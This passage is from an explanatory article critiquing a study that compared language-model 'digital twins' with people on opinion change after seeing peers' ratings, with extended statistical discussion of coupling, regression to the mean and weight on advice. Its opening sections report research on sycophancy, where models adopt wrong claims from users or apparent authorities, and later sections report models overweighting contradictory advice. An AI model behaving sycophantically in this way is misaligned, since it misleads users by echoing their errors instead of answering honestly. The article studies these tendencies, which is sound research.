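Sycophancy is hard to apply to the twins because it means deferring to the user, and the neighbours were third parties whose opinions were included in the prompt. A model that deferred to whoever wrote the prompt would have had no obvious reason to agree with the neighbours, except that the prompt included an instruction to consider their views.

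Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models are more likely to follow a wrong claim when it comes from the user. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed the user somewhat more often than they followed a neutral third party, but they followed apparently credible sources, such as an expert or several independent sources in agreement, far more often than either. Telling a model that only an independent grader, not the user, would see its answer made little difference to how often it followed the user's mistake.

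Shapira and colleagues therefore regard sycophancy as a failure of a generally useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information. On this view, a model gives too much weight to an assertion that comes with little evidence, whoever makes it. This fits the twins' behaviour better than approval-seeking does. Each neighbour's rating came with a reason, and a model that gives too much weight to written claims would move towards the neighbours' ratings even if it were not seeking their approval.

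The same researchers also found that models differ widely in how often they adopt a suggested answer. In a comparison where half the suggestions were right, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78 per cent of the time and a credible source's 98 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5 did so 21 and 27 per cent of the time. Making a model less sycophantic may therefore also make it more stubborn, and its social influence correlation would probably fall too.

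In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found evidence that agreeing with users and deferring to sources are at least partly separate. They measured how a model's internal activity shifts when a "verified source" endorses a wrong answer, then removed that shift while the model was answering. In three models, this cut agreement with the source by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, and agreement with a mistaken user by far less. Removing the shift linked to the user reduced agreement with the user far more than agreement with the source. One of the three models was gpt-oss 20B, which had the second-highest social influence correlation among the twins. In that model, removing the source's effect even slightly increased agreement with the user.

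A single tendency to give in would not easily explain this, but partly overlapping tendencies could. Shapira and colleagues found such an overlap when they disabled a tiny set of parameters that supported sycophancy in open models. The models deferred to users less, but also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

None of these experiments asked a model to play a particular person, and most used exam or trivia questions with a definite answer. Still, their results make it doubtful that sycophancy in the strict sense explains the twins' behaviour. It is more plausible that the twins rely too heavily on whatever the prompt contains, or simply follow an instruction to consider the neighbours.

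### Which people were the twins copying?

It is also unclear whether the twins' neighbours were all human. In the treatment group a chatbot replaced one peer, and Proma and colleagues don't say which condition the 341 participants came from.

The sample of 341 people probably came from only one condition, but it could be either. The 1,265 participants were divided among four topics and two conditions, so two topics would account for about 630 people across both conditions, or about 316 in one.

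The answer affects how to interpret the models' values as much as the human one. If the twins saw the chatbot's well-supported answers, some of their movement was a response to good evidence, and calling it conformity would be misleading. They would also have been reading text by another language model, which they may find more or less persuasive than people do. Naming the condition, or publishing the correlations separately for each condition, would answer the question.

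### Limits the researchers acknowledge

Proma and colleagues mention three main limits. The personas had little detail, the twins had no memory of earlier rounds, and the tests included no closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. They suggest adding information such as news habits and life experiences to the personas, and they think closed models might imitate people better.

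The experiment by Pohl and colleagues is relevant to two of these limits. Their six main models included the closed models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which also failed to reproduce people's initial opinions from a persona. Demographic and personality details made no consistent difference to accuracy, so adding more details of the same kind is unlikely to make the digital twins more accurate, though lengthy interviews might.

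Predictions improved greatly when the model was given the person's real initial rating. Five of the six models then showed no significant overall tendency to predict final ratings that were too high or too low, but individual predictions were still off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest error, although its initial ratings had been the closest to those of the matched people in the election experiment.

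The election comparison would be much easier to interpret if its twins had also started from people's real ratings. Each twin would then have had the same gap to peers as its human counterpart, so any difference between the two correlations would have come from how the twins and the people responded to that gap.

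## Can the correlation be high when nobody was influenced?

The correlation can be high without any influence because the participant's initial rating enters the calculation twice. The researcher subtracts it from the peers' average to get the gap and from the updated rating to get the belief change, so a random error in the initial rating shifts both in the same direction. Suppose Anna's settled opinion of a statement is 2, but she is in a sceptical mood and answers 1. Her peers average 2, so her gap is +1. She ignores them and later gives her settled answer of 2, a change of +1. If she had been in a generous mood and answered 3 at first, both numbers would have been −1. In either case she seems to conform, although her peers had no effect on her.

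Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, explain that two calculated quantities can be correlated merely because they share a component, which statisticians call mathematical coupling. A closely related effect is regression to the mean, in which an unusually high or low measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. In many trials of blood pressure drugs, for example, patients who started with the highest pressure improved the most, and researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for them. The pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

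### Conforming to ratings that nobody saw

Experiments on facial attractiveness have produced apparent conformity without peer influence. Yu and Chen (2015), in *The need to control for regression to the mean*, asked 13 students in China to rate 280 photographs of women's faces from 1 to 8. After each rating, a computer generated a group rating that the students never saw. Yu and Chen told them that the average rating from 200 other students was on the screen but invisible.

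Half an hour later the students rated the faces again, and their ratings had moved towards the hidden ones. In a regression, the difference between the group's rating and the student's initial rating predicted how much the student's rating later changed, with a coefficient of 0.082. When Yu and Chen added the initial rating to the regression as a separate variable, the coefficient on the difference fell to 0.005, which is indistinguishable from zero.

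This happened because the scale had ends. The computer couldn't set the group rating above a student's own rating of 8, so faces with high ratings mostly got lower group ratings, and faces with low ratings got higher ones. High and low ratings also tend to move toward the middle the second time.

In *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity*, Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons (2015) ran a similar experiment with 54 women at the University of Bonn, but showed the group ratings to only half of them. Both halves appeared to conform, though the effect was larger among the women who saw the ratings. Among those who didn't, a face's rating fell by 0.374 points the second time for every point by which its first rating had exceeded that woman's average.

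The researchers subtracted this natural drift from the rating changes of the women who had seen the group ratings. The women's average conformity score, based on a correlation calculated separately for each woman, fell from 0.235 to 0.100. More than half of the apparent conformity was therefore a statistical artefact, but the rest was real.

The artefact could be larger in a rate-and-revise experiment with real peers. In the face experiments, the computer set the gap, and the initial rating restricted it only near the ends of the scale. With real peers, the gap is the difference between their rating and the initial rating, so any mood or slip that affected the initial rating also affects the gap.

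### The correlation to expect without influence

How large the artefact is depends on test-retest reliability, which is how closely a participant's answers agree when the same question comes twice with nothing new in between. Suppose that nobody influences anybody. Participants' initial and updated ratings both have variance σ², and the correlation between them is the test-retest reliability *r*. Each participant sees *n* peers, whose ratings also have variance σ² and are unrelated to the participant's and to each other. Then

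variance of the gap = σ² + σ²/*n* = σ²(1 + 1/*n*)

variance of the change = σ² + σ² − 2*r*σ² = 2σ²(1 − *r*)

covariance of gap and change = σ² − *r*σ² = σ²(1 − *r*)

The covariance is positive because the initial rating has a minus sign in both the gap and the change. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two variances gives

correlation without influence = √[(1 − *r*) / (2(1 + 1/*n*))]

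With three peers, the formula gives these values:

| Test-retest reliability | Correlation without influence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 |
| 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |

If participants answered at random, the correlation between their change in rating and the gap from their initial rating to the peers' average would be 0.61. With a very large number of peers it would be 0.71, because the peers' average would barely vary and the gap would depend almost entirely on the initial rating. Chiolero and colleagues derive −0.71 for the correlation between a first measurement and the change from it to a second, unrelated measurement.

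The values 0.32 and 0.49 happen to match the published correlations for people and for some of the language models, so the correlations alone can't show whether the participants were influenced. The match doesn't show that noise produced the published correlations, because nobody has measured the reliabilities in that experiment, its data only partly meet the assumptions, and the formula is for Pearson's correlation, whereas the published values are Spearman's.

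Zero is the wrong benchmark. Proma and colleagues mark every correlation in their comparison except Qwen3 4B's as significantly different from zero, but participants with imperfect reliability could produce such a correlation without being influenced.

Stroke researchers have had a similar dispute. Many patients seem to recover about 70 per cent of the movement they could regain, so those with the worst impairment improve most. Critics objected that coupling alone could produce this pattern. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* (Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues, 2022) defends the rule but agrees that testing the correlation against zero is inappropriate. Researchers should compare it with the value expected if there were no real effect.

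### The ends of the scale

A participant who starts at 0 can only move up, and the peers' average is almost certainly above 0, so any change will look like conformity. The same is true in reverse for a participant who starts at the top of the scale.

Suppose a model's twins start evenly spread over the five ratings from 0 to 4, and their neighbours are people whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.25, as in the election experiment. One twin in ten changes its rating by one point, regardless of its neighbours' ratings. Ratings of 1, 2 or 3 move up or down at random, while a 0 can only rise and a 4 can only fall. The correlation is then about 0.16. If half the twins start at 0 and half at 4, the same rate of change produces a correlation of about 0.30, nearly as high as the published human value.

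This matters especially for the reasoning models. Proma and colleagues found that the most common initial rating was 0 for all six of them and 2 for most of the other models. If a reasoning model recognises a false statement and rates it 0, that rating can only go up.

Looking only at participants who changed their rating doesn't solve the problem. In the example with evenly spread ratings, the correlation among the twins that slipped would be about 0.50. Much of the 0.62 correlation that Proma and colleagues found among participants who changed their rating in the climate experiment could also come from the ends of the scale and from coupling.

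### How noisy are people and models?

There is good reason to doubt that noise explains the whole correlation, because the formula assumes that participants answer afresh the second time. Both the people in the climate experiment and the digital twins could see their first rating. A participant who sees that she answered 2 may repeat it. If she changes it by accident, she is as likely to go up as down, whatever her peers think. Such accidental changes add nothing to the correlation except at the ends of the scale.

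People also kept their first rating about three quarters of the time. If the remaining quarter were all random one-point changes, and ratings were spread evenly over the climate experiment's seven-point scale, the correlation would be about 0.19. Proma and colleagues found 0.31 to 0.34. Larger random changes, or more ratings near the ends of the scale, would raise this figure, so noise could account for a good part of the human correlation but probably not all of it.

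The best evidence on noise in models comes from repeated surveys. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 31 models fill in workplace questionnaires as 30 Lithuanian employees, 20 times for each employee. Test-retest reliability ranged from 0.52 for DeepSeek 3.2 to 0.93 for several models, including GPT-5.4, with a median of 0.87. Of the 31 models, 23 matched or exceeded 0.78, the published figure the paper uses for people. With three peers, the formula would give about 0.42 for the least reliable model, 0.22 for the median model and 0.29 for people.

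Models are therefore not always noisier than people. But these reliabilities are for averages over several questions, and a single rating is usually less reliable. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) tested single ratings by asking three models ten times how each of 340 Americans would answer two questions about vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had reliabilities of 0.97 to 0.98, while GPT-5.4-mini had reliabilities of 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

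The human figure of 0.78 is a poor guide to two ratings given minutes apart. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) points out that a human retest also reflects changes in people and their circumstances between sessions, while rerunning a model measures only the randomness of its sampling. In the Bonn experiment, where the women gave their ratings in two sessions, a drift of 0.374 points implies a reliability of about 0.63 if the spread of ratings stayed the same. Those women rated 180 faces with no reminder of their first answers, so people who rate one statement and see their rating again should be much more consistent.

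The digital twins were probably noisier than most of the models in these surveys. Proma and colleagues ran them at a temperature of 1.2, while Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė set it to 0.7 where a model allowed, and Huang and Lee used 0.2. Many of the twins also ran on small models. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), the variance of repeated agreeableness scores was 9.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.68 for the much larger DeepSeek. *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) found that larger models repeated their opinions more reliably, but that models did so less reliably when they reasoned before answering.

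Noise could therefore help explain why smaller models tended to have higher social influence correlations, but it is unlikely to explain the highest values by itself. Llama 3.2 3B had a correlation of 0.55. Under the formula, noise alone would produce that value only if reliability were about 0.19, far below any reliability in these surveys. Noise is also a less likely explanation here because the second prompt reminded the model of its first answer.

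Random changes alone don't easily explain Qwen3 4B's correlation of −0.02 either. The model ran at the same temperature with the same prompts, and its initial ratings were mostly low, so random changes should have produced a positive correlation. It may have rarely changed its ratings at random, or it may sometimes have moved away from its neighbours' ratings, cancelling out the artefact.

### Differences in spread

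Even if noise had no systematic direction, a group with more varied initial ratings would tend to have a higher correlation. Its gaps would be larger and would cause larger movements, which would be easier to distinguish from unrelated changes.

Suppose everyone moves a fifth of the way towards their peers, and unrelated causes add changes with a standard deviation of half a point. If initial ratings varied as much as people's did in the election experiment, the correlation would be 0.50. With the same neighbours, it would be 0.43 for Gemma 3 4B, whose ratings varied least, and 0.60 for gpt-oss 20B, whose ratings varied most.

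Some of gpt-oss 20B's high published correlation may therefore come from its extreme initial ratings. Extreme ratings can't explain Gemma 3 4B's correlation, which was much higher than people's even though the model's ratings varied less.

A single correction wouldn't work for every model. In the vaccine survey by Huang and Lee, the variance of the models' answers ranged from about 0.25 to 1.6 times the human variance, and the same model's answers could vary more than people's on one question and less on the other.

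### Truth, arguments and repeated rounds

Participants can also move towards their peers because both are moving towards the truth. Suppose a twin first rates a false statement 3, and its neighbours, most of whom know it is false, average 1. If the twin recognises its mistake on reconsidering the statement, it will move towards its neighbours without being influenced by them. Choosing peers at random doesn't remove this problem when a researcher pools different statements, because whichever peers the computer picks will tend to rate a false statement low.

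Participants who are influenced may not be conforming to a number. A participant who learns something from a peer's written reason has been influenced, but might have reacted the same way to reading the same sentence in a newspaper. The social influence correlation reflects both the effect of the argument and the tendency to follow the group.

Pooling three rounds from each participant can distort the correlation itself, as well as exaggerate its certainty. Bland and Altman warn in a note on medical statistics that correlating repeated observations from several people as if they were a simple sample can be highly misleading. If some people always start low and drift up while others always start high and drift down, the pooled correlation can be strongly positive even if no individual moves further when their peers are further away.

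Schnuerch and colleagues could avoid this by calculating a correlation for each participant, because everyone had rated 180 faces. Three rounds are too few for that, but a researcher can still get a more accurate margin of error by repeatedly drawing whole participants at random from the data, with all their rounds, and measuring how much the result varies.

### Asking again without peers

The most direct check is to ask a second group the same question twice without showing them any peers, then calculate their gaps using the peers they would have seen. Any correlation in this group must come from coupling, regression to the mean, the ends of the scale or second thoughts about the truth. For twins, this would take one extra run in which the second prompt omits only the neighbours and the instruction to consider them.

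The extra run should be repeated several times. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, and recommends retesting even at temperature 0.

A researcher can't isolate influence by subtracting the no-peer correlation from the ordinary one, because the effects of noise and influence aren't additive. Noise raises the correlation when influence is weak and lowers it when influence is strong. Suppose participants move a tenth of the way from what they would otherwise have answered towards three random peers. Under the earlier assumptions, the correlation rises from 0.44 to 0.50 when their reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.6. If they move three tenths of the way, the same fall in reliability lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.71.

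Schnuerch and colleagues therefore corrected the individual changes before calculating any correlations. Their method assumes that ratings drift equally whether or not people see a group rating. Yu and Chen note that this assumption might fail because people who are told about a group rating but not shown it may become less sure of themselves and more likely to change their ratings. A no-peer condition that doesn't mention peers avoids this problem.

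A rough check that needs no new data is to correlate the change with the average of the two measurements instead of with the first one, as Oldham proposed in 1962. This correlation is zero if the first and second measurements are equally spread out, however noisy they are. Goldsmith and colleagues prefer to compare the two spreads directly. In a study of peer influence, noise alone should leave the updated ratings about as spread out as the initial ones, while people moving towards their peers should bring the ratings closer together.

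The check isn't conclusive. Slips that move answers away from the ends of the scale also narrow the spread, and Chiolero and colleagues show that the spread can widen if people differ greatly in how they change.

### Shuffling the peers

Another check on existing data is to randomly reassign the peers among participants, recalculate the correlation, and repeat this many times. If the real peers produce a higher correlation than almost all the shuffled sets, the real peers probably had some influence. Shuffling only among people who rated the same statement also removes the effect of everyone moving towards the truth. Peers whom participants chose need separate treatment because they resemble the participant in ways that random peers don't.

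The shuffled correlation can be high even without the artefact, though. If perfectly consistent participants all moved a fifth of the way towards three random peers, the real correlation would be 1 and the shuffled one would still be 0.75. This is because people who move towards their own peers also tend to move towards the middle, where most other people's peers are. Shuffling can therefore help show that the particular peers mattered, but not how much of the original correlation was due to influence.

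### Separating the initial rating from the peers

A regression gives a better estimate of how much the peers mattered:

updated rating = *a* + *b* × initial rating + *c* × peers' average + error

Here *c* is how many points the updated rating rises when the peers' average rises by one point and the initial rating stays the same. When peers are chosen at random, noise in the initial rating is unrelated to who the peers are, so it doesn't bias the estimate of *c*. A separate constant *a* for each statement accounts for differences between true and false statements. Proma and colleagues could run this regression for people and for each model with the ratings they already have.

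The regression can mislead if participants choose like-minded peers. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* uses simulations to demonstrate the general problem. Suppose Ben's settled opinion is 3, but he answers 2 by mistake. The friends he has chosen average 3 because they share his settled opinion. When he later corrects his answer to 3, the change appears in the regression as his friends' influence.

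In the climate experiment, the correlation between people's initial ratings and their peers' average was 0.42 in the similar condition and 0.18 in the randomised one. If these correlations reflected settled opinions and reliability was 0.8, then *c*, measured in standard deviations, would be about 0.10 in the similar condition and 0.04 in the randomised one even if nobody was influenced. The randomised condition is therefore safer to use.

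Researchers can also keep only cases where initial ratings were similar for participants shown higher peer ratings and those shown lower ones. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an experiment where this was necessary because the group rating had to be at least three points away from the child's. Only faces that a child had rated 4 or higher could get a lower group rating, and only those rated 5 or lower could get a higher one.

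Matching discards data. Schnuerch and colleagues add that removing or adjusting for extreme ratings may lead researchers to underestimate conformity if people pay more attention to a group after giving an extreme answer.

### Replaying a trial with different ratings

Language models allow a check that is impossible with people. A researcher can give a model the same persona, statement, initial rating and reason again and change only the neighbours' ratings. Suppose the twin's updated rating averages 1.4 over many runs when the neighbours all answered 1, and 2.2 when they all answered 3. Raising the neighbours' ratings by two points has then raised the twin's average updated rating by 0.8. Neither coupling nor regression to the mean can explain this increase, because the initial rating is identical every time, and sampling noise averages out over the runs.

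If a researcher changes a neighbour's rating from 1 to 3 but keeps a written reason arguing that the statement is false, the model receives contradictory information. The researcher could instead vary the ratings without any reasons, then repeat the test with reasons that fit the ratings. The difference between the two results would show how much the reasons contribute.

The trials should include different initial ratings, such as those of the matched people, because a twin that starts at 0 cannot lower its rating.

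A person who went through the same trial twice would remember it, so the closest human equivalent is to take people with the same initial rating, randomly choose which of them see higher ratings, and compare the two groups. Franzen and Mader would have come close to this with their political questions if they had also asked participants for their opinions beforehand.

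## Do models change their answers more often than people, or by more?

The social influence correlation measures how consistently participants' changes follow the gap between their answers and their peers' answers. Even with every artefact removed, it would not show how far participants move. A higher correlation for models could mean that they change their answers more often than people, that they change them by more, or only that their changes follow the gap more consistently.

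Three other quantities help to separate these possibilities. Researchers can count the share of trials in which a participant changes their answer at all. They can average the size of the changes, treating a fall of one point like a rise of one point and counting an unchanged answer as zero. They can also calculate the weight on advice, the fraction of the distance from the first answer to the advice that the final answer covers:

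weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), someone first estimates 150, hears an estimate of 163 and settles on 155. They moved 5 of the 13 points toward the advice, so its weight is 5/13, or about 0.38. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. In a rate-and-revise experiment, the peers' average serves as the advice, so the weight is the change in the participant's belief divided by the initial gap between that belief and the peers' average.

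### The same influence, two correlations

Suppose a person and a model each go through 20 trials. In ten of them the peers' average is two points above the participant's initial rating, and in the other ten it is two points below. The person keeps their initial rating in 14 trials and changes it to match the peers' average in six, three in each direction. The model moves its rating halfway to the peers' average in twelve trials, six in each direction.

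| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a change | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Size of each change | 2 points | 1 point |
| Average movement over all trials | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Average weight on advice | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Social influence correlation | 0.55 | 0.77 |

For the person, the products of gap and change add up to 6 × 2 × 2 = 24, the squared gaps to 20 × 4 = 80 and the squared changes to 6 × 4 = 24. The correlation is 24 / √(80 × 24), or 0.55. For the model, the products also add up to 24, but the squared changes add up to only 12, so the correlation is 24 / √(80 × 12), or 0.77. Spearman's correlations are the same.

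The model's correlation is higher because the person's few large moves vary more than the model's many small ones, and the formula divides by that variation. If the gaps are the same size in both directions, and a participant covers the same fraction of the gap whenever they move, the correlation does not depend on that fraction. It equals the square root of the share of trials in which the participant changes their answer, which is √0.3 for the person and √0.6 for the model.

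### When the gap is close to zero

The weight on advice cannot be calculated when the advice equals the first answer, because the formula then divides by zero, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) points out in a discussion of how doctors use suggestions from a computer. A participant who keeps their answer in such a trial may be sticking to their own view or following the advice, and researchers cannot tell which from the numbers. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, which compared people with schizophrenia to a control group, left out 2.33 per cent of answers for this reason.

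Gaps slightly above zero are more troublesome because they give a weight on advice that looks usable. If a participant starts at 2 and her three peers answer 2, 2 and 3, the gap is a third of a point. She can't move a third of a point on a whole-number scale. If she goes up to 3, her weight on advice is 3, and if she goes down to 1, it is −3. If she ignored her peers in nine other trials, a single trial with a weight of 3 would raise her average from 0 to 0.3.

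One remedy is to drop trials with small gaps and limit the remaining ratios to between 0 and 1. But on a scale from 0 to 4, dropping small gaps would discard much of the data, and limiting the ratios introduces a bias. If the participant with the small gap moved up or down at random, her weights of 3 and −3 would become 1 and 0, so her average would be 0.5 instead of 0, even though she never looked at her peers' answers.

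A safer choice for short scales is to pool the trials and fit a single weight by least squares:

pooled weight = Σ(gap × change) / Σ(gap²)

Trials with tiny gaps then count for little. In the 20-trial example, the pooled weight is 24/80 = 0.3 for both participants, which matches their average weights. Pooling doesn't solve the problem of noise, because the initial rating still enters the calculation twice. With three random peers, a test-retest reliability of 0.72 and no influence, the same assumptions that gave a correlation of 0.32 also give a pooled weight of 0.21.

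### How much weight people give to advice

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) provides the human baseline. It pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. Participants typically estimated a number, such as the distance between two cities, then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. The average weight on advice was 0.39 (confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42).

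The usual benchmark for the weight given to advice is 0.5. If two people's estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them halves the variance of the error, and no other weighting does better. By this standard, people tend to give advice too little weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. One explanation is that they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. The benchmark is higher with several advisers. With three equally good peers, the participant should give a quarter of the weight to their own estimate and three quarters to the peers' average. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, found that people who received recommendations from two AI systems kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast, which is the ideal share if all three forecasts are equally good.

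The description of the adviser made the clearest difference to how far people moved their answers. They moved 32 per cent of the way towards the adviser's answer when the description suggested poor advice, 37 per cent when it was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested good advice.

The true human average may be somewhat below 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were less likely to be published. They also point out that researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero, which pushes the average up.

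For neutral advisers, the weight was 0.35 if the question had a definite answer and 0.55 if it was subjective or uncertain, such as a forecast of share prices. The weight for political opinions is likely to be lower than 0.55. In the climate experiment, people kept their rating about three quarters of the time, so if everyone who changed had moved exactly to their peers' average, the average weight would have been only about 0.25. People may hold political views more firmly than guesses about share prices.

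Groups with the same average weight can also respond to advice very differently. Himmelstein and Budescu describe people as declining advice, adopting it completely or compromising. If four people in ten adopt the advice completely and the rest ignore it, the average weight is 0.4, the same as if everyone moves four tenths of the way toward it. It therefore helps to report how often participants change their answers separately from how far they move when they do. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) reported the two separately in a study of how more than 1,100 people used suggestions from an AI or from other people.

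*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* found that people's use of advice also depends on how far it is from their first estimate, in a more complicated way than earlier research had assumed. Comparisons between people and models are therefore cleanest when both start from the same ratings, as they did in the main experiment by Pohl and colleagues.

### More often, but in smaller steps

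In the Reddit experiment by Pohl and colleagues, 391 people rated a statement on each of three topics, including universal basic income. Half saw a version of the statement that argued the opposite. They gave ratings from −2 to 2 before and after reading three comments from a forum where people invite others to change their view.

For each topic, the researchers assembled three packages of comments by hand. One had two comments in favour and one against, another had one in favour and two against, and the third was fairly neutral. Each participant read a package chosen at random. The model received the same statement and comments, a persona, and the person's initial rating and familiarity with the topic. This produced 1,173 pairs of human and simulated final ratings for each of the six main models.

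| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | p-value | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.119 | < 0.001 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.073 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.058 | 0.058 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.055 | 0.082 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.021 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.011 | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The average difference shows only whether a model's ratings were too low or too high overall. Because the researchers tested six models, they required a p-value below 0.0083, and only Llama 3.3 70B failed the test. The absolute error ignores the direction of each mistake, so mistakes in opposite directions can't cancel out. GPT-5 Mini, for example, had almost no overall bias but the second-largest error for individual people.

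The table lacks a useful baseline, the error from predicting that nobody will change their mind. This error equals the average size of people's changes. A model whose error is no lower predicts people's final ratings no better than their initial ratings do.

On every topic, people were far more likely than models to leave their rating unchanged, and models made many more one-point changes. When people did change their rating, they tended to move it further. Over all trials, the average size of change was slightly larger for models, but the standard deviation was larger for people, at 0.87. That figure could not have exceeded 0.5 if nobody had moved more than one point, so some people must have done so.

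Pohl and colleagues suggest that models trained to follow instructions tend to take an option whenever the prompt mentions it. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the concern about the election experiment, whose prompt asked the twins to explain their update.

The models also drifted towards neutral, choosing the middle of the scale more often than people did after reading the comments. Most of them chose "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" less often. This drift can inflate the social influence correlation, because peers' averages also tend to lie near the middle. A twin that moves from 4 to 3 because the model favours moderate answers will seem to follow neighbours who average 2.

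Some changes depended on the wording of the statement. Gemini 3 Flash lowered its average support for a universal basic income by 0.54 points when the statement was in favour of it, and by only 0.05 when the statement was against it. People's support fell by similar amounts, 0.43 and 0.36.

The models were also poor at predicting which comments people would find convincing. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the three comments with their simulated counterpart's, scoring agreement from −1 to 1. The average scores were between −0.04 and 0.02, about what random rankings would give. People disagreed widely about which comments were best, while each model tended to favour the same ones whichever person it was simulating. A model can therefore get the average final opinion about right without reacting to the arguments as people do.

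### What the simulated people needed to know

When the models had to guess people's initial ratings, all six underestimated how many people start with extreme views. After they updated these guesses, every model's final ratings differed significantly from people's (p < 0.0001). Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which a simulation starts from real opinions but moves a little further from them each round, until the models are updating from opinions that real people wouldn't hold.

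Personas contributed little by comparison. The researchers removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the prompts of three models. With both removed, the average difference for GPT-5 Mini moved slightly closer to zero, from 0.011 to −0.005, but it grew from 0.055 to 0.073 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.118 to 0.129 for Llama 3.3 70B. Removing only the demographic details made Qwen3 32B's bias statistically significant, but it was no longer significant when the personality scores were removed too.

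This comparison tests only overall bias, so personas might still help a model predict particular individuals. There is reason to doubt that they would help much, though, because apart from one category of employment, no demographic detail or personality score was noticeably related to how people's own opinions changed.

### What the election data could still reveal

If models make small changes often, they could show a higher social influence correlation than people even when peers influence them no more on average, as in the 20-trial example. We can't tell from Pohl and colleagues' experiment whether this happened to the digital twins in the election experiment. Participants in Pohl's experiment read comments without ratings, so there was no numerical gap between their answers and their peers'. The prompts and most of the models were also different.

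Proma and colleagues found a larger average belief change in models than in people, but rises and falls cancel out in that average. If ten twins each raise their rating by one point, the average change is 1, but if five raise it by two points and five lower it by two, the average is 0, although each rating moved twice as far. A model whose ratings start near the bottom of the scale can easily have a large average change because most of its changes are upwards.

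Answering this question would require reanalysing the data, but not a new experiment. The researchers could report the share of unchanged ratings, the average absolute change and the pooled weight for people and each model. If a model changed its ratings more often than people but had the same pooled weight, its higher correlation would reflect a different pattern of changes. A higher pooled weight would be better evidence of greater influence, provided it remained after checks for noise and drift towards the middle.

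### Too much weight on disagreement

Models can also respond very differently to advice that contradicts them and advice that agrees with them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London tested this without human participants in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a given city. A second prompt then gave an answer said to come from another language model, along with that model's accuracy, from 50 to 100 per cent. The researchers had made up both the answer and the accuracy. The adviser agreed with the model in some trials, disagreed in others, and in others its answer was blank.

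The researchers read the model's confidence directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. They then compared the change in confidence with that of an ideal observer who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If *p* is the initial confidence in an answer and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, then

new confidence = *p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

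Suppose a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should fall by 17 points, to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63 per cent, and it should keep its answer. In the main tests, on Google's Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice moved confidence on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, a fall 2.58 times as large would take the model's confidence to about 37 per cent, and it would probably switch. Supporting advice moved confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

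Under the formula, the new confidence falls below one half exactly when the initial confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. An ideal observer would therefore switch below 60 per cent confidence when the adviser is 60 per cent accurate, and below 70 per cent when the adviser is 70 per cent accurate. Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not until its confidence reached 92 and 96 per cent respectively. Even when the adviser was right only half the time, so that its answer carried no information, the threshold was 77 per cent.

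These figures come from trials in which the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. In those trials, the model changed its answer 85 per cent of the time when it received opposing advice. When it could see its first answer, the rate fell to 39 per cent. Kumaran and colleagues corrected for the extra confidence that came from seeing the answer and still found that the model gave opposing advice about twice the ideal weight.

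The trials with blank advice measure noise directly. Judging by the published averages, the model changed roughly 12 per cent of its answers when its first answer was hidden. It changed none when its first answer was visible, even at a temperature of 1. The digital twins in the election experiment could also see their first ratings, so this result supports the view that random changes don't explain most of their high correlations. The support is limited because a choice between two latitudes leaves less room for random change than a five-point rating of a political statement.

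GPT-4o also gave opposing advice too much weight and held on to answers it could see. A small DeepSeek model didn't follow the advice at all.

Comparing these results with the human average of 0.39 does not show that people take too little advice and models too much, because the two benchmarks differ. Bailey and colleagues' benchmark of one half assumes an adviser as good as the participant, whereas Kumaran and colleagues told the model how good the adviser was and measured changes in confidence. People might also overreact to an adviser who flatly contradicts them in a choice between two answers.

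### People and models on the same task

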